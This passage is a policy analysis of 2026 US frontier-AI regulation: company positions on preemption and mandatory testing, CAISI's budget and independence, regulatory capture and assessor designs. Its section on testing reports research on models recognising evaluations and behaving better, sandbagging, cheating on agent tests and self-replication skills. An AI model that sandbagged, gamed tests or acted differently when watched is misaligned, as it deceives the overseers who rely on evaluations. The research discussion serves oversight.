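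Developers' support for the state laws that passed is also weaker evidence of where they stand than it seems, because a developer gives up little by endorsing a law it already obeys. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with California's. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the most demanding state bills failed, and the ones that became law mirror what the industry already does.

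### The proposals of June 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published federal proposals eight days apart. OpenAI wants CAISI to test the most capable models before release, but without the power to block them. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release, as it can ground an unsafe aeroplane. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* described his ideas as going far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

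Anthropic's proposal is stricter in some respects, but OpenAI's is firmer on whether the government should see a model before the public does. OpenAI would require developers to admit a government tester before each major release. The *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay, would require developers to engage an independent evaluator regularly, but that evaluator could be a private organisation, and government testers might take over the job only later.

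The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to displace state laws on the same frontier risks. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that states lack the classified information and technical staff to judge national-security risks, and that differing laws would take money from safety work, especially at small companies. He also said that developers had been going through federal cyber tests before the government had finished writing the rules, and that they needed a predictable process.

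Anthropic says in its framework that Congress should not displace state law unless the federal rules match or exceed the framework's strongest measures, and even then only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risks. Under its proposal, complying with the federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found Anthropic's draft bill, which *Politico* published in October, much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, the Commerce Department could never set standards for them, and federal law would have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws. The draft does not seem to meet the condition on preemption that Anthropic had set in June.

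The rule that officials must persuade a court before blocking a model was less of a reversal, because the June framework had listed this rule among several ways to prevent abuse of the blocking power. But Hashim points out that the draft required the judge to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model available. The draft also barred every other agency or official from suspending a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would apparently have prevented another order like the one Lutnick sent in June.

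Anthropic has described its draft bill in different ways. In October a spokesperson said it represented the framework's proposals, which were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement by Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, calling the bill a translation of the framework that left out some of what Anthropic wanted. Hashim reported that Cimino, within days of the leak, also called the preemption wording "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it.

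On 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had requested the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he had never read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He also accepted that the preemption wording was too broad, 华尔街见闻 reported. Amodei may well not have read the draft, but his lobbyists were showing it to the people who write laws, and the company at first defended it as its policy.

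However, Amodei says that after SB 53 Anthropic worked for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing the Illinois law. At the end of November, he also asked Congress for measures well beyond the October draft, including evaluators inside each company and a limit on how quickly developers may use new models to build their successors.

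### The autumn agreements

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for developers to slow the improvement of their models in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the heads of other large AI companies soon expressed support. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed it had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks.

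The agreements that followed were all voluntary. At the signing of the White House accord on 29 September, Amodei told reporters that how to address AI's risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In December the six signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

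Microsoft did not sign the accord, but on 9 November it joined OpenAI, Anthropic and six countries in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate", according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign. No signatory of either document accepted a government power to delay a release.

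The next table gives each company's latest position in these documents and statements. A dash means that they leave the question open.

| Company | Tests with governments by agreement | Compulsory testing | Power to block | Federal law displacing state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, by a private or government evaluator | Yes | Only under strong federal rules, though its October draft asked for more |
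| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, by CAISI once it is ready | No; wanted licensing in 2023 | Yes |
| Google | Yes | — | — | Yes, in 2025 |
| Microsoft | Yes | Proposed in 2023 | Proposed licensing in 2023 | Lobbied for a ban on state rules in 2025 |
| xAI | Yes | — | — | — |
| Meta | — | — | — | Lobbied for a ban on state rules in 2025 |

### Why the positions moved

Amodei attributes the change to new evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability he considers proof that AI models now matter to national security. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) traces a remarkable shift in Washington's debate, especially among Trump's officials, to the same announcement. Both June proposals followed within about two months. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international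 effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research.

Between May 2023 and May 2025, models became far more capable, yet Altman went from requesting licences to warning against government approval. New evidence of danger cannot explain that change. The political climate is the more obvious explanation, because a new administration had made clear that it wanted less regulation, though Altman may have sincerely become more worried about Chinese competition. Amodei partly concedes that the political climate influenced his own position. In his June essay, he describes transparency laws and similar measures as inadequate, but says "they have felt like all that was possible".

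Fear of state laws is a more plausible motive for OpenAI than for Anthropic, which was helping to pass such laws. In March 2025, OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. In June 2026 it asked again, this time in return for compulsory testing, as one would expect if state laws were becoming more threatening. OpenAI could answer the suspicion that it mainly wants to escape state laws by supporting a bill that requires testing but leaves states free to go further, as the House SAFE AI Act outline would. It could also agree that state laws should stay in force until CAISI is ready to test, which would prevent the gap that Khan fears if preemption comes first.

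Some critics think the companies want to hold back rivals. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026) quotes Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, who said Amodei's call for regulation had the "foul taste of a market leader that wants to freeze the market", though he admitted this was difficult to prove. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. Small firms would be exempt, so the cost would fall mainly on Anthropic and its largest competitors, but a growing rival would also face it after crossing the threshold. A company that mainly wanted protection would try to lower the threshold or make newcomers pay for their own tests, so a company's lobbying on those two details could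 indicate its motives.

Hashim suggests another motive for the October draft, that Anthropic wanted to protect itself after being harmed by a capricious executive branch. The dates give this some support. Amodei asked for a power to block releases two days before Commerce shut down Fable 5, and the draft that made such a power so hard to use came after the shutdown. But the June framework already contained several safeguards against political abuse, so the shutdown order may only have strengthened an existing worry.

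Timing alone can't show whether developers changed their positions in 2026 out of real alarm or political calculation, because Mythos increased both. Some people also think Anthropic helped create the climate it was responding to. After the June order, Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering", Just Security reported. Internal documents from before April 2026 would help distinguish the two motives by showing whether a company privately wanted stricter rules than it publicly asked for.

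Without such documents, the best evidence will be how the companies act when their interests conflict with their stated beliefs. Amodei has promised to lobby in person for strong rules over the next few months. If Anthropic endorses a bill that lets officials suspend a model before a judge rules, it will be accepting a power that the government has already used against it. If OpenAI is mainly concerned about danger, it should keep asking for mandatory testing even if Congress refuses to override the state laws.

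## Could a government tester be both competent and independent?

Delaying a release is worthwhile only if testers can find a real danger during the delay and report it truthfully. Testers who are both skilled and independent are hard to find because most people who know how to test frontier models work for the companies that build them.

### Staff and money

CAISI, which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year. Its British counterpart gets about eight times as much, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion.

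The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it. IFP assumes that each employee costs $350,000 a year, and adds other overheads, outside contracts and computing. We can use those assumptions to estimate roughly how many people each budget could support.

| Budget | Dollars a year | Staff it could support |
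|---|---|---|
| CAISI's appropriation | 10 million | 22 |
| The same with half of a two-year federal loan, as in fiscal 2026 | 15 million | 33 |
| The president's request for fiscal 2027 | 27 million | 59 |
| IFP's estimate of the full need | 84 million | 185 |
| Great American AI Act draft | 100 million | 220 |

With a 45-day hold and 30 new models a year, the government would need about five teams of testers. CAISI's appropriation would pay for four or five people on each team, with nobody left to manage them or write new tests. IFP budgets more for developing tests and standards ($24.6 million a year) than for running tests and monitoring the field ($13.7 million). Computing accounts for under $6 million of the $84 million total.

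The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately, and it would also have to cover licensing private assessors and running the draft's transparency rules. The draft would let Commerce pay technical staff as much as the vice president's salary, a little under $300,000. That is more than the $195,200 on which IFP bases its estimate, but leading AI companies can offer experienced researchers several times more. CAISI's legal basis would also expire after three years, which could make recruiting harder.

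Some of this has support in both parties. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Obernolte to put CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop reported that Obernolte proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could say exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

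CAISI has a leadership problem that money would not solve. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, July 2026). The head of NIST now also runs CAISI.

### What tests measure well and badly

Hacking is the easiest dangerous ability to test, because an attack either works or fails. Testers build a network of computers, hide a file on one of them and see whether the model can get it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated company had no staff defending it, so the result is weaker evidence that the model could break into a well-guarded bank.

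Biology is harder to test, because a model can answer expert questions well without being much use to a beginner. In a 2025 virology quiz, OpenAI's o3 answered 44% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. But in Active Site's trial that summer, about 5% of the novices using AI models completed the core laboratory tasks, compared with about 7% of those using only the internet. The difference could easily be chance, and the AI group did somewhat better on several individual tasks. The quiz probably overstated the danger, but newer models had replaced the ones in the trial by the time its results came out.

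Loss of control is harder still to test for. Testers can measure some of the abilities a model would need to escape its developer. Models' success rates on the UK institute's tests of self-replication skills, such as obtaining computing power and copying themselves to it, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. But testers also need to know whether a model would try to escape, and that may depend on rare circumstances. If a model misbehaves in one session out of 10,000, a tester who runs 1,000 sessions has a 90% chance of seeing no misbehavior, and would need about 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing one case. If customers ran ten million sessions a day, the same model would misbehave 1,000 times a day.

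The summer's incidents were rarer than that. Anthropic first found three break-ins, or about one in every 47,000 test runs. Someone who examined 1,000 of those runs at random would have had a 2% chance of finding one. Testers can improve these odds by building situations that tempt a model to misbehave, if they think of the right temptation.

Self-improvement has no agreed measure. If a model wrote nearly all of a company's code but people still chose every experiment, it is unclear how much faster the research would go. Khan's objection that OpenAI's blueprint relies on test methods that do not yet exist applies most to self-improvement and loss of control. The companies also own the relevant records, such as those showing how researchers spend their time.

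### Models that recognise a test

A test of behaviour is less useful if the model can recognise it as a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations. Shown one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that they had trained o3 to avoid covert actions, such as hiding a mistake from its user. The rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often that it was probably being tested, and further experiments showed that this belief made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

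In the earlier example of 1,000 models, ten of them dangerous, the test caught eight of the ten. If dangerous models recognised the test half the time and behaved well whenever they did, it would catch four. A model that passed would then have a one-in-150 chance of being dangerous, instead of one in 450.

A model might also hide an ability by failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In December 2025 the UK institute and its partners described an exercise in which one team trained models to sandbag and another tried to catch them. The second team could not reliably distinguish sandbagging models from models that were actually weak by questioning them. Retraining worked much better, and training on a single correct example was often enough to bring back the hidden ability. A tester who can retrain a model can therefore trust a low score more than a tester who can only question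 it.

Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, a problem CAISI's research blog has covered in tests of AI agents. A tester who missed the cheating would report an ability the model lacked. Testers can catch some cheating by reading transcripts, but the transcript of a single run can be hundreds of pages long.

### How companies capture a regulator

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion a year to five AI developers and costs the public the same amount. Each developer gains $200 million and has a strong reason to hire lobbyists. Each American household loses less than $8, too little to justify spending an hour reading about the rule. Politicians hear mainly from the developers, who can also help with campaigns and jobs.

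Stigler thought that established firms especially wanted the state to keep out competitors. Testing rules could do this through fees and thresholds. Khan calls them a "tollbooth" at the point where a start-up becomes a frontier developer. In a press release from Rep. Obernolte's office, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors say that tying the Act's duties to large AI spending avoids this problem.

They are mostly right. A developer would need an annual audit only if, over three years, it had spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million in revenue. For a firm just above those limits, a $2 million audit would equal 12% of annual revenue but only 0.6% of annual AI spending. The costlier requirement to keep a licensed assessor would start at $10 billion of spending and $5 billion of revenue.

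Dependence on the industry for people and knowledge is a more serious risk. Khan thinks a revolving door is almost unavoidable, because a credible tester has to hire people who have worked at frontier companies, and many will go back. Research on American patent examiners suggests this could make testers more lenient. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were more lenient towards other firms they might plausibly have joined.

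CAISI also gets some of its methods from industry. In October the AI company Scale published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, a frontier developer, bought 49% of Scale in 2025, and officials may use DualChem to judge Meta's models. That doesn't make DualChem a bad test, but Khan warns that whoever defines a benchmark also defines what counts as dangerous, even if the law around it looks neutral.

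### Evidence from AI policy

Proving that an industry has captured its regulator is much harder than finding evidence of lobbying. Under the standard Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), a critic has to explain what the public interest requires, then show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended this shift and acted to bring it about.

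Most of the evidence on AI falls short of this standard. The campaign-finance group OpenSecrets counted 158 organisations lobbying the US government on AI in 2022 and more than 450 in 2023, but these counts don't show whether the lobbying worked. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies setting the policy agenda, 13 direct advocacy and ten influence over academics. These informed opinions help identify where to look, but the study did not measure whether any rule became worse.

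*Time* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials not to treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk under the AI Act, and the final law did not. But lawmakers added separate duties for those models, despite opposition from much of the industry. Whether the public lost overall depends on what one thinks a good law would have contained. No study appears to have shown a government AI tester softening a finding to please a developer.

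There is better evidence of political pressure on testers. On 26 June 2026 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). In October Reuters, citing The Information, said that three senior CAISI officials would report to the same two men (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). By November CAISI had stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported. Critics feared that the White House might alter or mute findings to help the industry. Others thought a closer connection to the president might bring CAISI more money and attention.

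If the White House suppressed a bad result at a developer's request, that would be capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Nobody has produced evidence of such a request. Officials might instead withhold a result to hide a flaw from foreign hackers, or to avoid embarrassing a president who had praised the companies. Withholding the result harms public trust in all three cases, because outsiders cannot tell why it was withheld.

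### Would a voluntary tester be freer?

A voluntary tester depends on the companies more than a mandatory one does, though many people who fear capture conclude that the government should keep testing voluntary or stay out of it. If a voluntary tester publishes a harsh report, the developer can withhold its next model, leaving the tester with nothing to test. That gives the tester a reason to soften its reports even if the developer never makes a threat. A legal right of access removes this pressure, though staff may still want jobs at the company later.

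Compulsion also gives companies more reason to capture the tester, which limits this reply. A company has little reason to win over officials whose reports it can ignore, but if those officials can delay a product worth billions, it will hire their former colleagues, fund research that supports its position and complain to the president. A power to block releases therefore needs stronger safeguards than a right of access.

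Badly drafted legislation could also preserve companies' influence over the tester. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no level of government could use that information to regulate the company's activity. These restrictions make sense when companies volunteer information. In a mandatory system, they could let a developer block publication of an embarrassing finding if a court counted CAISI's own test results as the company's information.

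### Four kinds of tester

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses it | Main advantage | Main threat to its independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory | Taxpayers | The law | Access to secret intelligence | Politicians, and future employers |
| Licensed verification organisation | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | Freedom to pay market salaries | Fear of losing the client |
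| Self-regulatory body | Its member companies | The law or the members | Access to the industry's engineers | Control by its members |
| Assigned assessor | Developers, through a common fund | The government | Market salaries without the need to please a client | Too few assessors without ties to the industry |

Khan prefers a government laboratory, at least for now. Governments usually license private assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, as with cloud services, whereas there are only about five frontier developers. Officials can also use secret information about weapons and foreign hackers. But five developers may produce 30 models a year and many more updates, and civil-service pay makes it hard to recruit enough testers. Congress could get around the pay limits by having a contractor run the laboratory, as contractors already do at the nuclear-weapons laboratories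 at Los Alamos and Livermore.

The FRONTIER Act takes the second approach. Each very large developer would hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that Commerce had licensed after finding it independent of the AI industry. The assessor would judge whether the developer's precautions were good enough that the benefits of its models outweighed their catastrophic risks. It would send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not quietly ask for changes to the final version. Commerce could order an extra assessment to check the result.

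Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, likes that several organisations would compete and could lose their licences if their work failed in practice. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that assessors can update their methods as the science changes, whereas a technical standard written into law is fixed.

Competition between assessors can encourage leniency when developers choose who assesses them. The market would have only about five clients, so an assessor that lost one might lose a large part of its income. A developer could not be sure of getting a favourable report, but it could hire a more lenient assessor next time. Commerce would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models the assessor had approved proved inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This is a strong incentive only if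 somebody discovers the failure. Victims of a disaster could rarely sue the assessor, because they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection from lawsuits, however, assessors might struggle to get insurance.

### A FINRA for AI

Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let AI companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump created to carry out the White House accord. He used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the best-known self-regulatory organisation, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

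FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects their firms and can fine or expel them. Its members fund it, which gives it more money and practical knowledge than a government agency might have. But its power comes from the state. Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join, and the SEC approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the force has no statutory authority. Without a new law, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave a FINRA-style body.

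FINRA's history shows the danger of letting an industry have too much influence over its regulator. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police the dealers, who had too much influence over it. The organisation had to give members of the public more seats on its board and separate its regulators from the market it ran.

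An AI body would be less protected from pressure by its members than FINRA is. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can risk annoying one of them. A body with the accord's six signatories would lose perhaps a sixth of its income if one left. But a small industry may police itself well when one firm's accident hurts every firm. American nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Its inspectors have a good reputation, but they work alongside a government regulator that can shut a reactor down. The courts may also insist on a government role. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

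### Assigned assessors

The best evidence on choosing assessors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment with 473 plants. Some chose and paid their auditors as usual. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of their measurements.

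The usual auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and their plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to random assignment. Pollution is also easier to check than an AI model's intentions, because a second team can measure the same chimney.

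Congress could adapt this by keeping the FRONTIER Act's licensed organisations but letting Commerce assign them. Developers would pay into a fund, and assessors could not assess a developer that gave them other business. Assignments of two or three years would give assessors time to learn how a company works. The main difficulty would be finding enough skilled assessors with no ties to the developers, though politics could also be an obstacle. In 2010, after credit rating agencies had given high grades to bad mortgage securities that their clients were selling, Congress told the SEC to study a similar system for ratings, but the SEC never adopted it.

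A well-funded government laboratory looks best for hacking and weapons tests, because those tests are fairly reliable and benefit from secret intelligence. Assigned assessors are better suited to the slower work of examining a company's records and precautions, and they could repeat some of the laboratory's tests. Using both would make it harder for a president or a company to suppress a finding, because either would have to silence two organisations.

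### Making independence last

A cooling-off rule, which bars officials from joining a company their agency has recently tested, would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make recruitment harder. A researcher willing to give up $600,000 a year to spend two years at CAISI might refuse if the rule added a third year without industry pay. Congress could limit the ban to companies whose models the official had personally tested, or pay people while it lasted.

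Departing staff can also take secrets to their new employers. In the 2010s the accounting firm KPMG hired people from the body that inspects American audits and got advance lists of the audits that body would check. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff exams. An AI developer that hired someone from the government tester could similarly learn the questions in a secret biology test and train its next model to answer them. The tester should therefore replace its secret questions regularly.

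If CAISI had to publish its reasons, pressure from either side would be easier to see. For each model, it could be required to state within a fixed time what it tested, what access it had, what it found and what it withheld. It could put details useful to attackers in a secret annex for Congress. The FRONTIER Act already lets officials challenge a developer's deletions from a private assessor's report, but Commerce would decide the dispute. Khan also wants CAISI to publish its methods and have outsiders check them, while keeping the final say over their wording. She argues that when those methods become binding, the government should ask for public comment and explain any changes, so that companies cannot rewrite them in private meetings.

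Congress has less power to protect the tester's director. It used to bar the president from dismissing some officials without good cause, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against such protections. Oversight from outside the executive branch may be more durable. The FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, to report every year on whether private assessors were independent of the AI industry. Congress could have the office report on CAISI's independence too, and compare a sample of CAISI's unpublished findings with what CAISI told the public.

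## What would mandatory testing cost in innovation and international competition?

Mandatory testing would burden developers and their customers even if the testers were skilled and independent. Developers would have to do compliance work, delay releasing finished models, and plan around decisions they could not predict, and some companies might never enter the market. Compliance is the smallest of these burdens, and opponents of mandatory testing worry more about the others, especially whether China would gain from them.

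### Compliance, delay and doubt

If CAISI had the $84 million a year that IFP thinks it needs, and tested 30 models a year, each test would cost taxpayers $2.8 million. Developers would also have to lend staff. Ten engineers who each cost $1 million a year, an invented but plausible figure, would add $1.2 million per model if they spent a whole 45-day hold helping the testers. Congress could also make developers pay the taxpayers' share. The FDA charged drug companies about $4.7 million in fiscal 2026 to review a new medicine backed by clinical data. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's threshold for "very large" companies earns about that much in a day.

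Delay is usually more expensive, but the developer loses only the extra sales the new model would have brought, because customers keep paying for the old one during a hold. If a new model would raise that developer's revenue by 10%, a 45-day hold would cost it about $21 million. A company with ten times the revenue would lose about $210 million. Customers also have to wait for whatever the new model does better. The delays don't accumulate over the year, provided the developer keeps working during each hold. If it releases six models and each waits 45 days, the sixth is still only 45 days late.

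Uncertainty about whether a model will pass would add little to the average delay but make releases harder to plan. In the earlier example of 1,000 models, about 11% failed a single test. If every failure led to a further 45-day suspension, the average wait would rise from 45 days to 50, but a model that failed would wait 90. Developers would not know whether to book computing power and advertising for day 45 or day 90, and businesses planning to build on the model would have the same problem.

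The economist Ariel Stern measured something similar in a 2017 study of high-risk medical devices. The first company to seek American approval for a new kind of device waited about seven months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. Small companies were less likely to go first. Approval became faster once the FDA had published guidelines for that kind of device, so clear criteria are an easy way to reduce this delay. The criteria in Executive Order 14409 are unclear. Londono supported the order but worried that it was vague about how models and trusted partners would be chosen, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models*.

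### Evidence from privacy law and medicine

Studies of the European Union's data-protection law, which took effect in May 2018, come close to counting the companies that a rule discourages from starting. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store and found that about a third left the market after the law took effect, and that the number of new apps fell by half. Garrett Johnson and colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the law took effect, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. By the end of the year, websites were using as many suppliers as before.

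These results don't transfer easily to frontier AI. The European law applied to almost anyone who handled personal data, including a student with one app, whereas the main American proposals cover only developers that spend hundreds of millions of dollars. The app study also relied largely on comparing the market before and after the law, so other changes in the app business could explain part of the fall. On the other hand, losing one frontier developer would do more harm than losing many apps. If a testing law discouraged a sixth company from challenging the leading five, customers might pay higher prices for years.

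Economists who oppose licensing often cite Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of American drug law. Before 1962, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object to its application within a set time, usually 60 days. Congress then required companies to prove that a drug worked and to wait for the FDA's approval. The number of new drugs fell from about 42 a year in 1951–62 to about 16 a year in 1963–70. Peltzman blamed the new law for essentially the whole fall, and estimated that it harmed patients as much as a 5–10% tax on medicines would have.

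Later researchers doubted that the law had caused all of this. The number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962, and it fell in other countries too. Henry Grabowski and colleagues found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had not copied the American law. Some of the missing drugs would also have been of little value. When the FDA reviewed about 3,400 products it had allowed onto the market before 1962, it eventually found about 1,000 of them ineffective.

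Even if Peltzman was right about drugs, the study is evidence against licensing and requiring proof, not against holds. The system Congress abolished in 1962 was a hold in which a drug was approved automatically if regulators didn't object in time, and drug companies had thrived under it. Drug trials also take years, while the longest hold in any serious American proposal for AI has been 90 days.

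### How 90 days became 30

That 90-day period comes from the first version of Executive Order 14409. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May 2026, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

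David Sacks, who had left his job as Trump's AI adviser in March, had called the president to object to the order. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks had indicated earlier that week that he would not oppose voluntary testing. He then told Trump that it could work as a licensing system in practice, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order, so Trump was hearing from only part of the industry.

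Companies feared that a 90-day review would disrupt their product schedules or stop them from sharing models with allied governments for testing, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026). Even with the shorter window, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September to keep new models from British testers.

The cancelled draft described a "voluntary framework" giving the government access for up to 90 days before a model went to trusted partners, according to the text reproduced in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. It also contained the clause ruling out mandatory licensing, in the same words as section 3(c) of the signed order. Several people who had seen or heard about the draft also described it to CyberScoop as voluntary. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* contradicts the text by describing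 a "90-day mandatory pre-release review period".

The confusion probably comes from the negotiations. A week before the ceremony, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the planned system with drug approval. Axios's *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a source who said that some people had pushed for a mandatory framework, but that Sacks had secured a voluntary one. The draft that Trump refused to sign contained no mandatory requirements.

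Trump signed the revised order on 2 June. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, found only two notable changes. The maximum period of access fell from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14, and the commerce secretary gained a formal role in the consultations. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director who used to work for Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks may have won the battle but "lost the war".

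Cooksey's conclusion is fair. Developers could have refused access under either version, so cutting 60 days from the maximum didn't free them from any obligation. The shorter period also does little to ease the fear that voluntary testing will become compulsory. Taft advised developers that participation might become an industry norm anyway.

### What 45 days are worth

METR's work offers a rough measure of the technical progress lost when a release is delayed. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models could reach 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

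At one doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, a 45-day hold lasts about 0.41 of a doubling, which is a factor of about 1.33 (2^0.41). On the day when customers would otherwise have had a 27-hour model, they would have a model of about 20 hours.

| Hold | Share of a doubling | Factor | Time horizon instead of 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 0.19 | 1.14 | 24 hours |
| 30 days | 0.27 | 1.21 | 22 hours |
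| 45 days | 0.41 | 1.33 | 20 hours |
| 90 days | 0.82 | 1.77 | 15 hours |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for more uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case. A change within that range would keep the factor for a 45-day hold between about 1.3 and 1.4.

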